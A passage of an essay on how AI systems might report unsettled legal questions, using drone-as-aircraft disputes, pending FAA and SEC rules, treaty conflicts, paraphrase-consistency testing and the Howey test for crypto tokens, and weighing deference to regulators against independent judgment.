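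False balance can harm users. The registration rule that Congress restored carried civil and criminal penalties, including up to three years in prison, so a hobbyist who thought the duty to register was doubtful could face prosecution. False balance also makes honest hedges less useful, because users cannot tell which doubts deserve their attention if a model adds "experts disagree" to every answer.

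An AI model can state the law firmly without endorsing it. Taylor may still think that registering model planes is pointless, and the AI can set out his reasons in full if someone asks whether the rule is a good one. Kavanaugh likewise separated what the law is from whether it is good when he left the wisdom of the 2012 ban to Congress.

### What is still open

The FAA's reading does not settle what "aircraft" means in a private contract. At a wedding in California in 2016, a photography firm's drone hit a guest, who lost sight in one eye. The firm's liability policy excluded injuries caused by aircraft, and in 2018 a federal trial court held in *Philadelphia Indemnity v. Hollycal* that the insurer did not have to pay. According to Business Insurance (2018), the court ruled that a drone is an aircraft even if it carries no passengers or cargo.

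That ruling does not settle the question, because nobody opposed the insurer's motion in court. Before the suit, the guest's lawyer had argued that a drone with a camera is a piece of equipment, according to the newsletter Coverage Opinions. The law firm Covington (2021) also notes that the policy did not define "aircraft". Butler's *Drone Accident Excluded Under CGL Policy's Aircraft Exclusion* (2018), by a law firm that welcomed the result, described the ruling as the first on the question as far as the firm knew. It also mentions that the insurance industry had already written exclusions specifically for drones. An AI system should tell a photographer who asks about coverage that one trial court has sided with an insurer after hearing only one side, and that the photographer's policy may contain a definition or a drone exclusion that decides the matter.

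The law on shooting down drones is only partly settled. Damaging, destroying or disabling an aircraft is a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and the criminal code defines "aircraft" about as broadly as the aviation statute does. In June 2026, deputies in Florida arrested a man who had allegedly fired a BB gun at a sheriff's drone. The trade site DroneXL (2026) wrote that firing at a drone is a federal felony even if the shot does no damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape* (2026) is more cautious, saying only that police who disable a drone "may implicate" the law.

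The text of this statute supports DroneXL's view that a drone is an aircraft. DroneXL's further claim about harmless shots is less secure, since the words it relies on concern damage and destruction, and a miss would have to count as an attempt. Courts have had few chances to rule on such points. According to DroneXL (2021), an indictment in Florida was the first prosecution for shooting down a drone. The plaintiff in an earlier Kentucky lawsuit had asked a federal judge to declare that a drone is an aircraft and that landowners may not shoot at it. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge tosses suit against property owner who shot down hovering drone* reported that the judge dismissed the suit for lack of federal jurisdiction, so he did not rule on the question.

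A model can be unsure about the federal statute and still confidently tell an angry homeowner that shooting at a drone is a bad idea. *Unfriendly skies*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, described federal prosecution as unlikely, but it also reported that a Long Island man who had allegedly shot at a drone faced charges of criminal mischief and prohibited use of a weapon.

The least settled questions concern the air just above private land. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, lists several in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020). The FAA claims authority over air safety from the ground up, and officials told the GAO that the lowest flight altitude for drones is "the blades of grass". But the U.S. Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Causby* that landowners have rights in the "immediate reaches" above their property. It is unclear how high these rights extend,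 whether they allow an owner to exclude drones, and how much power they leave to states and cities.

By September 2020, only one federal court had ruled on the merits of who may regulate low-altitude flights. It struck down a city's near-total ban for conflicting with FAA regulations. Another court had doubted whether Congress and the FAA could regulate every low-altitude flight. In its report, the GAO describes the competing positions and declines to say which is better. A model should do much the same when the law is unsettled. But a model relying on the report today would first have to look for later rulings, because the question may have been settled since.

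### Proposed rules and rules in force

Under the FAA's ordinary rules for small drones, operators must keep the aircraft within sight unless they get special permission. A planned rule called Part 108 would make flights beyond sight routine, and a model can easily present it as current law.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule, published on 7 August 2025, would in some circumstances require pilots of crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. The White House office that reviews regulations received the final version on 10 July 2026, and *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the office still had it on 3 December 2026. If a pilot had asked an AI system that day whether she had to give way to a delivery drone, it should have told her that the existing right-of-way rules still applied and that a change was pending.

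Many pages describe the proposal in detail, and some describe it as if it were already law. According to a post on a surveyors' forum, *Part 108 still isn't final*, at least one industry site reported the final rule in the spring of 2026 and had to correct itself. The forum is a weak source, but the mistake is easy to make. A model could also easily infer from a lawsuit that the rule already existed. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US states challenge FAA environmental review of commercial drone package rules* that 15 states and a Texas county sued the FAA in September over the environmental review behind the rule.

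A model also cannot infer the rule's status from the date alone. Congress required the FAA to issue the final rule within 16 months of the proposal, which makes the deadline 7 December 2026. But the agency published the proposal almost a year late, and missing a deadline does not bring a rule into force. Even after the deadline, a model would need to find the published rule and check when it takes effect. If it cannot search, it should give the date of its information and tell the user that a decision was due.

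Sometimes the legal risk changes on a set date even though the statute stays the same. The Department of Justice's *Charging Policy Concerning Defensive Actions Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) tells prosecutors not to charge state and local officers under certain surveillance laws for tracking drones by radio signal without completing the required training. The policy applies only to actions before 1 December 2026. Unless the department has extended it, an answer based on a news story from June would mislead an officer who asked in December.

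### Reporting that the law gives no answer

If the law still supports two conflicting answers after a model has checked the facts, purpose and date, the model needs a way to report that. *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, 2026) calls this ability formal irresolution. The paper distinguishes it from ordinary uncertainty in machine learning, which comes from limited information and can be reduced with more data. If two treaties impose incompatible duties on the same activity, more training data will not remove the conflict.

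They propose that a legal system built on a language model should have three types of output:

- a determinate answer, when the provisions it has found clearly support one conclusion
- a structured presentation of competing obligations, with a statement that the law is contested
- an acknowledgement of incompleteness, when it may have missed relevant provisions.

One example concerns three treaties on biodiversity. Researchers collect genetic material from marine life, partly in a coastal state's waters and partly on the high seas, using an Indigenous community's traditional knowledge. They put the genetic sequences in a public database, and a company later uses them to develop a product. The question is who has to share the benefits with whom.

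One part of the scenario has a settled answer. The newest treaty, the agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, requires its parties to give notice before collection and to ensure that the material and data go into public repositories. The community's claim is harder to settle. The Nagoya Protocol requires users of traditional knowledge to share benefits with the people who hold it, but its territorial scope excludes knowledge about genetic resources from the high seas. The newer agreement covers the high seas but doesn't settle how its benefit-sharing rules relate to the Nagoya rules. The system would show both sets of obligations and say that their relationship is contested. It would also warn that its search might be incomplete, and could check whether it had retrieved every article mentioned in the provisions it found.

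The evidence for this warning comes from a retrieval test. Experts annotated 377 provisions from the three treaties, recording who owes what to whom. Four language models then had to find the provisions relevant to 15 legal questions. The best model retrieved 53% of the relevant provisions (a recall of 0.53), and 77% of the provisions it retrieved were relevant (a precision of 0.77). The missed provisions were often duties that depended on several conditions or involved several parties, which are the provisions where the treaties interact in the most complicated ways.

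These results are a good reason not to present a list of retrieved provisions as the whole of the law. The test only measured retrieval, so it doesn't show that a model can recognise unsettled law. Nanda and colleagues constructed the three-output example themselves and did not test their claim that a conventional model would merge the treaties into a single confident answer. Fifteen questions from one field are also a small sample.

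The three outputs don't cover all six situations either, because none of them is for a missing fact or a pending change. A system with only these three might report a conflict between treaties when it should have asked where the researchers took their samples. The proposal also concerns conflicts between rules, whereas the insurance case involved only one rule, and the doubt was about what "aircraft" meant in it. A system could use the same format there, but it would have to present competing readings of one clause, which are harder to find than competing clauses.

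### The objection that hard cases have right answers

A follower of Ronald Dworkin would object that calling a legal question open because it is formally unresolved misdescribes the law. Dworkin's best-known example of principles deciding a case is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under his will. The New York statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, relying on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin thought the judges were working out what the law, properly understood, already required, rather than making new law. He imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and learning, who could find the interpretation that best fits and justifies all of a community's legal past. Dworkin thought that in a developed legal system, Hercules would almost never find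 a tie between competing answers.

Dworkin also distinguished uncertainty from indeterminacy. If lawyers cannot agree which side should win, they are uncertain, but one side may still have the better case. The claim that there is no right answer is itself a claim about the law and needs its own argument. A system that has found only disagreement therefore lacks grounds to announce that "the law does not decide this".

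The best reply is to make a weaker claim. A model can report that no court or legislature has decided a point and that competent lawyers disagree about it. Both statements can be true even if Hercules would know the answer, and they are what a person planning around the law needs to know, since two real judges may well decide the same insurance claim differently. Nanda and colleagues want the system to go further and report that the law itself has no answer. They may be right about treaties that different groups of states negotiated decades apart, with no common court to make them consistent, but the weaker claim is safer for an ordinary domestic statute.

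The philosopher John Horty's theory of precedent helps define where the law is open. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) explains it with Hart's rule against vehicles in the park. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it is motorised and dangerously fast, and that this outweighs the fact that people ride mopeds for fun. A later court must treat a motor scooter as a vehicle if the same reasons apply. It may not treat a child's tricycle as one, because a tricycle is not dangerously fast. But an ambulance involves a reason that no court has weighed, so the judge is free to decide either way. Fewer such cases remain as precedents accumulate.

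The ambulance example also shows the appeal of Dworkin's view. Few people would call it an open question whether an ambulance may drive into the park to reach an injured child, even if no court has ruled on it. A lack of precedent therefore does not by itself make a question open. The model should also check whether anyone has a reasonable argument for the other side.

### Looking for conflicting decisions

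The most direct way to find out whether a question is open is to search for authorities that disagree. Two English rulings on drones flying low over private land are an example. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the court in one found the flight unreasonably low because the drone could record clear footage of the site. In the other, the court asked whether the drone had entered airspace that the landowner could reasonably use. The firm considers it debatable how a court would treat a drone that flies low enough to film but too high to interfere with the use of the land. Two tests that would give different results in the same case are good evidence that the law is unsettled.

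Rulings can also appear to conflict when they do not. A keyword search on drones would return Geraghty's 2014 decision and the NTSB's reversal of it, which would look like one authority on each side. It would also show that Taylor won in 2017 and lost in 2018, although the two cases concerned different rules and arguments. The model has to check whether a higher body reversed a decision, whether a legislature later changed the statute, and whether the two courts were answering the same question.

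Formal languages for law can detect some conflicts and gaps automatically. Heydari and Leowald build on Catala, a programming language whose designers noticed that statutes usually state a general rule and then list exceptions. If one exception applies, a Catala program returns that exception's result. If two or more apply, it returns a conflict error. If none applies, it uses the general rule, as long as that rule's own condition is met. If the condition isn't met, it returns an "empty" error, which signals a gap in the rules.

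This method works only for conflicts between rules that someone has written into the program. Whoever encodes an insurance policy has to decide whether a drone counts as an "aircraft" before the program can run, and that may be the point in dispute. An empty result may also mean only that the relevant rule is in a statute nobody encoded.

### Asking the same question in several ways

Another approach is to ask a model the same question in several paraphrases and send it to a person if the model's verdicts differ. Half the paraphrases should ask whether the category applies and half whether it does not, with the same facts in each, so that the wording does not favour one side.

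The number of cases a firm sends to a lawyer depends heavily on how much inconsistency it tolerates from the model. In the insurance experiment by Purushothama and colleagues, a firm that sent a lawyer every scenario on which GPT-4's verdicts differed would have sent 133 of the 138. If it had tolerated up to two dissenting verdicts out of nine, it would have sent 13. The second policy is affordable, but it might miss open questions on which the model is fairly consistent.

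Suppose an insurance policy excludes "aircraft" without defining the word. Someone asks a model, in ten different wordings, whether the exclusion applies to injuries caused by a camera drone, and the model answers yes six times and no four times. The split might reflect a real division in the law, or the model might be so sensitive to wording that it would split on almost any question. The ten answers alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

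As a control, the same person could ask ten paraphrases of a question with a settled answer, such as whether the FAA may regulate a camera drone as an aircraft. If the model splits six to four on this as well, its split on the insurance question is not evidence about insurance law. If it answers yes all ten times, the insurance question itself is more likely to be causing the split.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the control. Let *p* be the chance that a change of wording alone makes the model depart from its usual answer, and treat the ten answers as independent. The chance of four or more departures is then

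P(X ≥ 4) = 1 − Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3.

If *p* is 0.1, the chance of four or more departures in ten is about 1%, so noise would rarely produce a six-to-four split. If *p* is 0.3, the chance is about 35%, and such a split would be unremarkable. The control questions are used to estimate *p*. One control is not enough, because a model with a *p* of 0.26 would still get ten out of ten on it about one time in twenty, and would show four or more departures on the insurance question about a quarter of the time. Ten controls with ten paraphrases each would give a much better estimate, but the figures would still be only a guide, because paraphrases of one question are not really independent.

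The controls should also be about as obscure as the question under test. The FAA's power over drones is well known, so a model might answer questions about it consistently but answer all insurance law questions inconsistently, even settled ones. Settled insurance questions would make better controls. The correct answer should be yes for some and no for others, since a model that always answers yes would pass any control whose answer is yes.

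Even with good controls, a split shows only that the question is difficult for the model. It may lack the relevant ruling, or it may fill in a missing fact differently each time. The reviewer should therefore see the reasons behind the verdicts as well as the count. If the "no" answers are all based on the assumption that the policy has a special clause for drones, someone needs to read the policy. If both groups of answers are based on the same policy but different readings of "aircraft", the question may be open.

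Agreement among models does not prove that a question is settled. They may agree only because they share a tendency, as seemed to happen with the landlord's notice in the survey by Patel and colleagues. Paraphrase testing can catch a model whose answer changes with the wording, but it will miss one that confidently takes one side of a real dispute.

### Testing whether models abstain

AbstentionBench (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, measures whether models decline to answer when they should. Its 20 datasets include questions with unknown answers, missing information, false premises or outdated facts. None of the 20 leading models tested abstained reliably, and larger models were little better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

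Nanda and colleagues cite this result as a reason to add a separate structure for reporting conflicts rather than rely on the model to stop when it should. The result only partly supports them. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for current ones. Abstaining is also a poor response to most contested categories. For example, someone who asks whether her policy covers a drone accident needs to hear both readings of it, not a refusal.

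A benchmark for contested categories would need equal numbers of settled and open questions, matched for subject and difficulty. It would report how often a model describes open questions as open and how often it wrongly describes settled ones as open. If it reported only the first rate, a model that replied "this is contested" to everything would get a perfect score.

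## Whose reading an AI system should follow

An AI model that looks up whether a crypto token is a security will find statutes, judgments, agency rules, officials' speeches, bills, academic articles and the seller's own description of the token. These range from sources that bind every court in the country to sources that bind nobody. When they conflict, the model needs to identify which questions each source can settle and who must follow the answer.

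### How far each source binds

The table ranks the main kinds of source in American federal law by how far they bind.

| Source | What it can settle | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | What the category covers, as far as the words reach | Everyone, unless the statute is unconstitutional |
| Binding ruling | How to read the statute | The parties, and all courts below the one that ruled |
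| Agency rule | Matters that Congress left to the agency | The public and the agency, until the agency repeals it or a court strikes it down |
| Guidance or staff statement | How the agency or its staff currently reads the law | At most, the agency itself |
| Official's speech | What one official thinks or plans | Nobody |
| Pending bill | Nothing yet | Nobody |
| Scholarly opinion | Nothing, though it may persuade a judge | Nobody |
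| A party's own label | What that party calls the thing | Sometimes the parties to a contract |

A statute ranks above a ruling because the legislature can overturn the ruling, as Congress did when it excluded independent contractors from the definition of "employee" after *Hearst*. Until then, courts decide what the statute means in practice. Before relying on a statutory definition, a model should therefore check how judges have applied it.

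The level of the court matters too. All American courts must follow the U.S. Supreme Court on federal law, and federal trial judges must also follow the appeals court for their region. But a trial judge's opinion binds only the parties to the case, and another judge on the same court may disagree with it.

Guidance is easy to overrate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American investment markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures trading. In March 2026 they published a joint interpretation, *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets*. In it the SEC notes that statements by its own staff have "no legal force or effect". The interpretation carries more weight because it comes from the commissioners. Jenner & Block's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* describes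 it as binding on the two agencies, while Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Interpretive Release on Crypto Assets Superseding 2019 Staff Framework* notes that it does not bind courts. Both law firms are right, but a client who heard from only one could badly misjudge the risk.

Even a high-ranking source may not apply yet. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, covers stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value against something like the dollar. It provides that a "payment stablecoin" from a permitted issuer is not a security. The act takes effect on 18 January 2027 or 120 days after regulators issue their final rules, whichever comes first, so a model has to check whether that exclusion is in force.

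The ranking measures binding force, not predictive value. A founder who asks whether the SEC is likely to sue her this year can learn more from the chairman's latest speech than from a 1946 judgment, but the judgment matters far more if she asks whether her token sale is lawful.

### Courts no longer defer to agencies

For forty years, American courts often reviewed an agency's reading of a statute under the doctrine from *Chevron* (1984). A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if the judges would have read the words differently. *Chevron* itself was a dispute about what a category covered. The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency had allowed a whole plant to count as one source,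 so a firm could add a dirty smokestack if it cleaned up another.

The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing companies had challenged a rule of the National Marine Fisheries Service, and lower courts had upheld it by deferring to the agency. The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires judges to use independent judgment on questions of law. It rejected the assumption that Congress means to hand a question to an agency whenever it writes an ambiguous statute, since many ambiguities are accidents. It also held that a statute has a best reading whether or not an agency is involved, which is close to Dworkin's view that hard cases have right answers.

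The government had defended deference by arguing that agencies know their subjects, that a single reading keeps federal law uniform, and that filling gaps in statutes is a kind of policymaking best left to political actors. The Court replied that judges can learn from an agency's expertise without being bound by its reading, that nothing shows Congress prefers a uniform reading to a correct one, and that interpreting a statute is legal work even when it is difficult. Three justices dissented in at least one of the two cases the Court decided together.

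Agencies still have influence in two ways. Congress can expressly give an agency the power to decide something, and a court must then respect the agency's reasoned choices within the limits of that power. An agency's reading can also persuade a court. Under *Skidmore*, an older case, the reading's weight depends on how thorough and well reasoned it is and on how consistent the agency has been. The token interpretation of 2026 has a mixed record by this standard. The SEC held roundtables and received over 300 written submissions before adopting it, but the interpretation replaced a framework that the agency's staff had published in 2019.

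In *Loper Bright*, the Court said that past holdings upholding particular agency actions still stand, even though the judges reached them through *Chevron*. A model would therefore be wrong to discount every pre-2024 ruling in favour of an agency. The change may also not be permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains that the Court found *Chevron* contrary to a section of the 1946 act, and Congress could try to amend that section.

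"Follow the regulator" was always an imperfect rule for a model. It is still a good guide to enforcement, but it is now a worse guide to what courts will do. The SEC has said that it will bring enforcement actions consistently with its interpretation, so the present commissioners are unlikely to act against an issuer who follows it. But an investor who wants her money back can still sue, and the judge will decide independently what the statute means. Renshaw, Hacker and Keating (2026), in *How 2nd Circ. Gave Loper Bright Real Force In SEC Cases*, report that the federal appeals court covering New York has already shown how Loper Bright may affect the SEC's own lawsuits.

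### The Howey test, applied to an invented token

American statutes define "security" with a long list that includes stocks, bonds, notes and the "investment contract". Congress never defined the last term, but the Supreme Court did in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), a case about a company that sold strips of a citrus grove with contracts to manage the trees and share the profits. The Court held that an investment contract exists when someone invests money in a common enterprise and reasonably expects profits from the efforts of others. Later courts have found investment contracts in sales of beavers, chinchillas and warehouse receipts for Scotch whisky.

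Suppose a start-up called Larder sells ten million LRD tokens at a dollar each. In its white paper, Larder promises a network on which restaurants will trade surplus food and pay fees in LRD. It names the engineers, gives a timetable and says that demand from restaurants should push up the token's price. Ana, who doesn't own a restaurant, buys 500 tokens at the launch.

Ana has clearly made an investment of money. Courts also accept goods and services as "money", so a buyer who exchanged programming work for tokens could satisfy this element. If Larder had instead given tokens to past users of its app, without announcing the gift beforehand or asking for anything in return, the element would be missing under the SEC's interpretation. The gift would not involve an investment contract, even if every recipient hoped to profit.

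A common enterprise usually exists where a promoter pools the buyers' money and they gain or lose together, although courts define the element differently. Larder puts all ten million dollars into one project, and the value of every LRD token rises or falls with it. The SEC once said that a common enterprise was not a separate requirement, but it abandoned that view in 2026 because later court decisions had insisted on the element.

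Ana also expects a profit, and the white paper gives her a reason to. Securities law generally does not apply to things people buy to use, so the case for applying it would be weaker for a restaurant owner who bought 50 LRD tokens to pay next month's fees. Many tokens attract both kinds of buyer. A court would look at how Larder marketed the token and at what each buyer intended.

The expected profit must come from the efforts of others, and courts ask whether those efforts are the essential managerial ones on which success depends. Larder's engineers have yet to build the network, and Ana will only wait. Routine clerical work would not be enough. According to the SEC, vague enthusiasm would not be enough either, but a plan with milestones, named staff and funding probably would. The awkward result is that a careful promoter who explains exactly what she will do is more likely to be selling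 an investment contract than one who promises nothing.

Larder's sale to Ana therefore looks like an investment contract, and Larder had to register the offer or find an exemption. Under the SEC's interpretation, the security is the arrangement under which Larder sold the LRD token, not the token itself. The land in *Howey* was likewise not a security. A user who asks "Is LRD a security?" may be asking about the token, Larder's launch or her own plan to resell, and the answer can be different for each.

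The answer can also change as Larder makes progress. In the SEC's view, a token separates from the investment contract once buyers can no longer reasonably expect the issuer to continue its promised efforts. If Larder finishes the network and publicly announces it, later sales of LRD would normally fall outside securities law. The same would be true if Larder publicly abandoned the project, though it might then face a fraud claim. Neither event would excuse a failure to register the original sale.

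### Two judges and one kind of sale

Suppose Larder also sells tokens through an online exchange, where buyers and sellers do not know who they are trading with. Ben buys 500 LRD there while the network is unfinished. He has read the white paper, but he cannot tell whether his money went to Larder or to another trader.

Two judges of the federal trial court in Manhattan took opposite approaches to this kind of sale in July 2023. In *SEC v. Ripple Labs*, Judge Analisa Torres held that Ripple had sold its XRP token as an investment contract to large institutions, which signed agreements with the company and knew it would receive their money. She held that Ripple's anonymous sales on exchanges were not investment contracts, because those buyers could not know whether they were paying Ripple. They might have hoped for a profit, but she did not think they could reasonably expect it to come from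 what Ripple did with their money.

Less than three weeks later, in *SEC v. Terraform Labs*, Judge Jed Rakoff refused to dismiss a case against a company whose tokens had collapsed. He rejected Torres's distinction because the *Howey* test did not depend on whether a buyer dealt directly with the seller. Terraform had promoted its plans to the public, so people who bought on exchanges had heard the same promises as everyone else and had as much reason to expect a profit from the company's work.

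Ben probably did not enter an investment contract under Torres's reasoning, but he probably did under Rakoff's. The rulings differ partly because Torres had a full factual record, while Rakoff had to assume at that stage that the SEC's allegations were true. But Rakoff also rejected Torres's distinction, and in December 2023 he granted the SEC summary judgment on its claim that Terraform made unregistered offers and sales. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Updated Guidance on Crypto Asset Classification* cites that judgment among the cases decided in the SEC's favor and predicts continued uncertainty until Congress passes a comprehensive law.

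Neither judge had to follow the other. The appeals court above them might have settled the question, but the SEC and Ripple dropped their appeals in August 2025. One trial judge ruled on one company's sales, and another rejected her approach, but a model that has read only the news coverage of *Ripple* could easily tell Ben that a federal court has ruled exchange sales lawful.

The SEC's 2026 interpretation takes elements from both approaches. Like Torres, the SEC separates the token from the deal in which someone sells it. But it accepts that a sale on an exchange can be a securities transaction if buyers would reasonably expect the issuer's promises to remain attached to the token. Ben has read a detailed plan on the company's own site and the planned work is still going on, so the SEC's test seems to favour treating his purchase as a securities transaction. A court could give the SEC's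 view some weight and still side with Torres.

### What changed after January 2025

The SEC began applying *Howey* to tokens in a 2017 report on a project called The DAO, and for some years afterwards it did so mostly by suing issuers. Critics, including some of its own commissioners, complained of "regulation by enforcement". The agency changed its approach after a new president took office. On 21 January 2025 its acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, set up a crypto task force, whose work led to the interpretation of March 2026.

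The SEC's interpretation sorts tokens into five classes. Digital commodities, collectibles and tools are not themselves securities. Stablecoins may or may not be. Ordinary securities recorded on a blockchain, such as tokenised shares, remain securities. The SEC names 18 tokens as digital commodities, including Bitcoin, Ether and XRP, but only on the basis of their features at the time. It says that *Howey* remains "binding legal precedent" and that it may revise its views after public comment. The interpretation doesn't cover tax law or anti-money-laundering rules, so the same token could be classified differently under those.

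One of the 18 is LBC, a token from the company LBRY. In 2022 a federal judge in New Hampshire ruled for the SEC, finding that LBRY had offered LBC as an investment contract. The ruling and the new list are compatible, because the judge considered how the company sold the token and the SEC is now classifying the token itself. But a model that followed whichever source was more recent might tell people that the ruling was wrong, which the SEC has not said.

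The SEC went further on 18 August 2026, when it proposed formal rules. According to the SEC's fact sheet, *Regulation Crypto Assets*, a start-up could raise up to $5 million over four years without registering, and other issuers could raise up to $75 million in any twelve months with fuller disclosure. Under a safe harbour, an issuer that had completed or permanently stopped the work it had promised could file a certificate saying so, and the SEC would then treat the investment contract as finished. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026) notes that the SEC could still challenge a certificate.

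If the SEC adopts these rules, they will bind more firmly than the interpretation does, but some parts will be more secure than others. Congress has expressly given the SEC power to exempt offerings from registration, and has let it define "qualified purchaser", the term through which the proposal would displace state registration requirements. *Loper Bright* leaves room for such delegations. The safe harbour may be easier to attack because it concerns the reach of "investment contract", a term courts have interpreted since 1946. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell observes that the proposed rules would leave the definition of that term to *Howey*.

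The SEC's proposed *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) changes nobody's rights until the SEC votes to adopt it. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026) warns clients to "take no action in reliance on the proposal as written". A model could easily miss this. One website's entry for the proposal labels it a proposed rule but gives an "effective date" of 21 August 2026, which was only the day it appeared in the Federal Register. The public could comment until 20 October.

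Congress has tried to settle the matter by statute. PYMNTS's *Crypto Market Regulation Is Running Out of Time at the Finish Line* (2026) describes the CLARITY Act as an attempt to decide when a digital asset is a security or a commodity, and which agency should supervise the firms that trade it. The House passed the bill by a wide margin, but it failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026, when it needed 60 votes to advance and received 49, with 50 against. CBS News's *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that all the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it.

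The vote leaves the existing statutes, and therefore *Howey*, in place, but it is not a ruling by Congress on what counts as a security. According to PYMNTS, legislators had largely agreed in July on how to divide supervision between the two agencies, and the main obstacles were disputes over ethics and stablecoins. The Senate could return to the bill, and the SEC could adopt its rules, at any time.

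The SEC's current position is more favorable to Larder than the underlying law. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, which is longer than a presidential term, so a company that sells tokens under one set of commissioners may have to defend the sale under another. The company could argue that it relied on the published interpretation, but a court would not have to accept that interpretation as correct.

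### Definitions that users and operators supply

Some definitions can come from the user rather than a public authority. A manager might tell a model, "For this spreadsheet, count couriers as staff," because she wants to know how many lockers to order. The model should do as she asks without lecturing her on worker classification, because the definition suits her purpose and nobody who uses the locker count will be misled about employment law.

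The same spreadsheet becomes a problem if the manager sends it to a lender or an insurer as a statement of the firm's workforce. These readers will probably take "staff" in its usual sense and may set a loan or a premium on that basis. The model often cannot know where a document will end up, but it can label the column "staff (including couriers)", which takes almost no effort and keeps the definition in the file. If the manager asks it to remove the label because the lender might object, the model should refuse, since the purpose would be to deceive the lender.

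Companies that build products on a model, known as operators, also supply definitions. A delivery company may instruct its support chatbot to call couriers "partners", and the chatbot can do so when it explains how to report a flat tyre. If a courier asks whether he is entitled to the minimum wage, the chatbot should tell him that the company treats couriers as contractors, that this label does not decide his legal status, and that he can ask a labour agency or a lawyer. An operator may reasonably keep its chatbot from giving detailed legal advice, but it should not be able to make the chatbot present the operator's side of a dispute as the law, because the courier would be the one harmed by believing it.

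American securities law treats sellers' labels in a similar way. The Supreme Court held in *United Housing Foundation v. Forman* (1975) that whether a transaction involves a security depends on its economic reality, not its name. Tenants in a housing cooperative had bought shares called "stock," but the Court decided that the shares were not securities. Calling LRD a "utility token" or "stock" would therefore not determine whether securities law covers it.

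What a seller says can still matter a great deal as evidence. Larder's promises helped to turn its sale into an investment contract, whatever name it used. The SEC also accepts an issuer's own definition in one case. If the issuer promised to make its network "decentralised", whether it has kept the promise depends on how it described decentralisation to buyers, not on what the market generally means by the word. This is fair because the buyers saw the description before they paid. Contracts use definitions in the same way. For example, an insurance policy can define "aircraft" for the insurer and the customer without changing aviation law.

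A model can therefore accept a stipulated definition when the people who will rely on the result know about it, or would not mind if they did. It should state the definition in the work when the work may reach someone else. It should not use the definition to answer a question, such as the courier's, that the person who supplied it has no authority to decide.

### The case against deferring to authority

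An AI system that defers to a regulator favours whoever holds office. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes how the SEC was aggressive towards crypto under President Biden and changed radically under President Trump, whose SEC chairman, Paul Atkins, had once advised the industry. A model that repeated the SEC's view as fact would have presented each administration's policy as law. It would have reversed many of its answers even though Congress had not amended the definition of "investment contract" and *Howey* still stood.

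Treating an official reading as final can also slow legitimate change. People who challenge official readings are often wrong, but the readings rarely improve unless somebody challenges them. In 1928 the Supreme Court of Canada held that women were not "qualified persons" eligible for appointment to the Senate. Five women appealed to the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, which reversed the decision in 1929. If everyone had consulted an adviser that treated the 1928 ruling as final, fewer people might have thought the appeal worth supporting.

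A model could avoid both problems by working out the best reading for itself, and it may reason better than a hurried official, but the power to settle what a word means would move to the company that trained it. Outsiders can't easily see that company's choices about training data and instructions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this shift the displacement of interpretive authority, one of the risks they attribute to ambiguity collapse. They mention reports that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave answers that tracked Musk's posts. They also cite studies in which models applied incompatible definitions of "hate speech" to moderation decisions, so what users may say could depend on which model a platform buys.

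Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that people can lose their part in shaping disputed concepts such as "fairness", because those who expect a machine's definition to prevail may stop offering their own. This worry is speculative, but it also applies to a model that always defers to the regulator's definition. Such a model would discourage people from arguing too, with the regulator's authority behind it.

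In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of statutes, which is weak support for having an AI model judge for itself. Judges may use independent judgment because the Constitution gives them the power to decide cases, and a higher court can correct them. Nobody has given a model that power, and its users mostly need to know what courts have decided or are likely to decide.

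### Reporting the position and the challenge to it

As a middle course, the model can report the binding position, name the body that holds it, and add the strongest current challenge to it. It does not have to endorse either. If a user asks which argument is better, the model can give an opinion and label it as one.

*Chevron* is a good test. At the start of 2024, a model should have reported that courts had to defer to reasonable agency readings of ambiguous statutes. It should also have said that the Supreme Court had not relied on the doctrine to uphold an agency's reading since 2016 and was about to hear a case on whether to overrule it. A business planning around a new regulation needed both facts, because the first alone, though correct, would have left it unprepared for the Court's decision in June.

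This approach would also have worked for tokens. In January 2023 Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, publicly criticised her agency's treatment of crypto, and Uyeda had voiced concerns the year before. Their speeches were not binding and had far less authority than the agency's formal position. But they were the most prominent challenge from inside the agency, which later adopted their view. In the Canadian case, a model taking the same approach would have reported the 1928 ruling, named the court and mentioned the appeal, without suggesting that the court was right.

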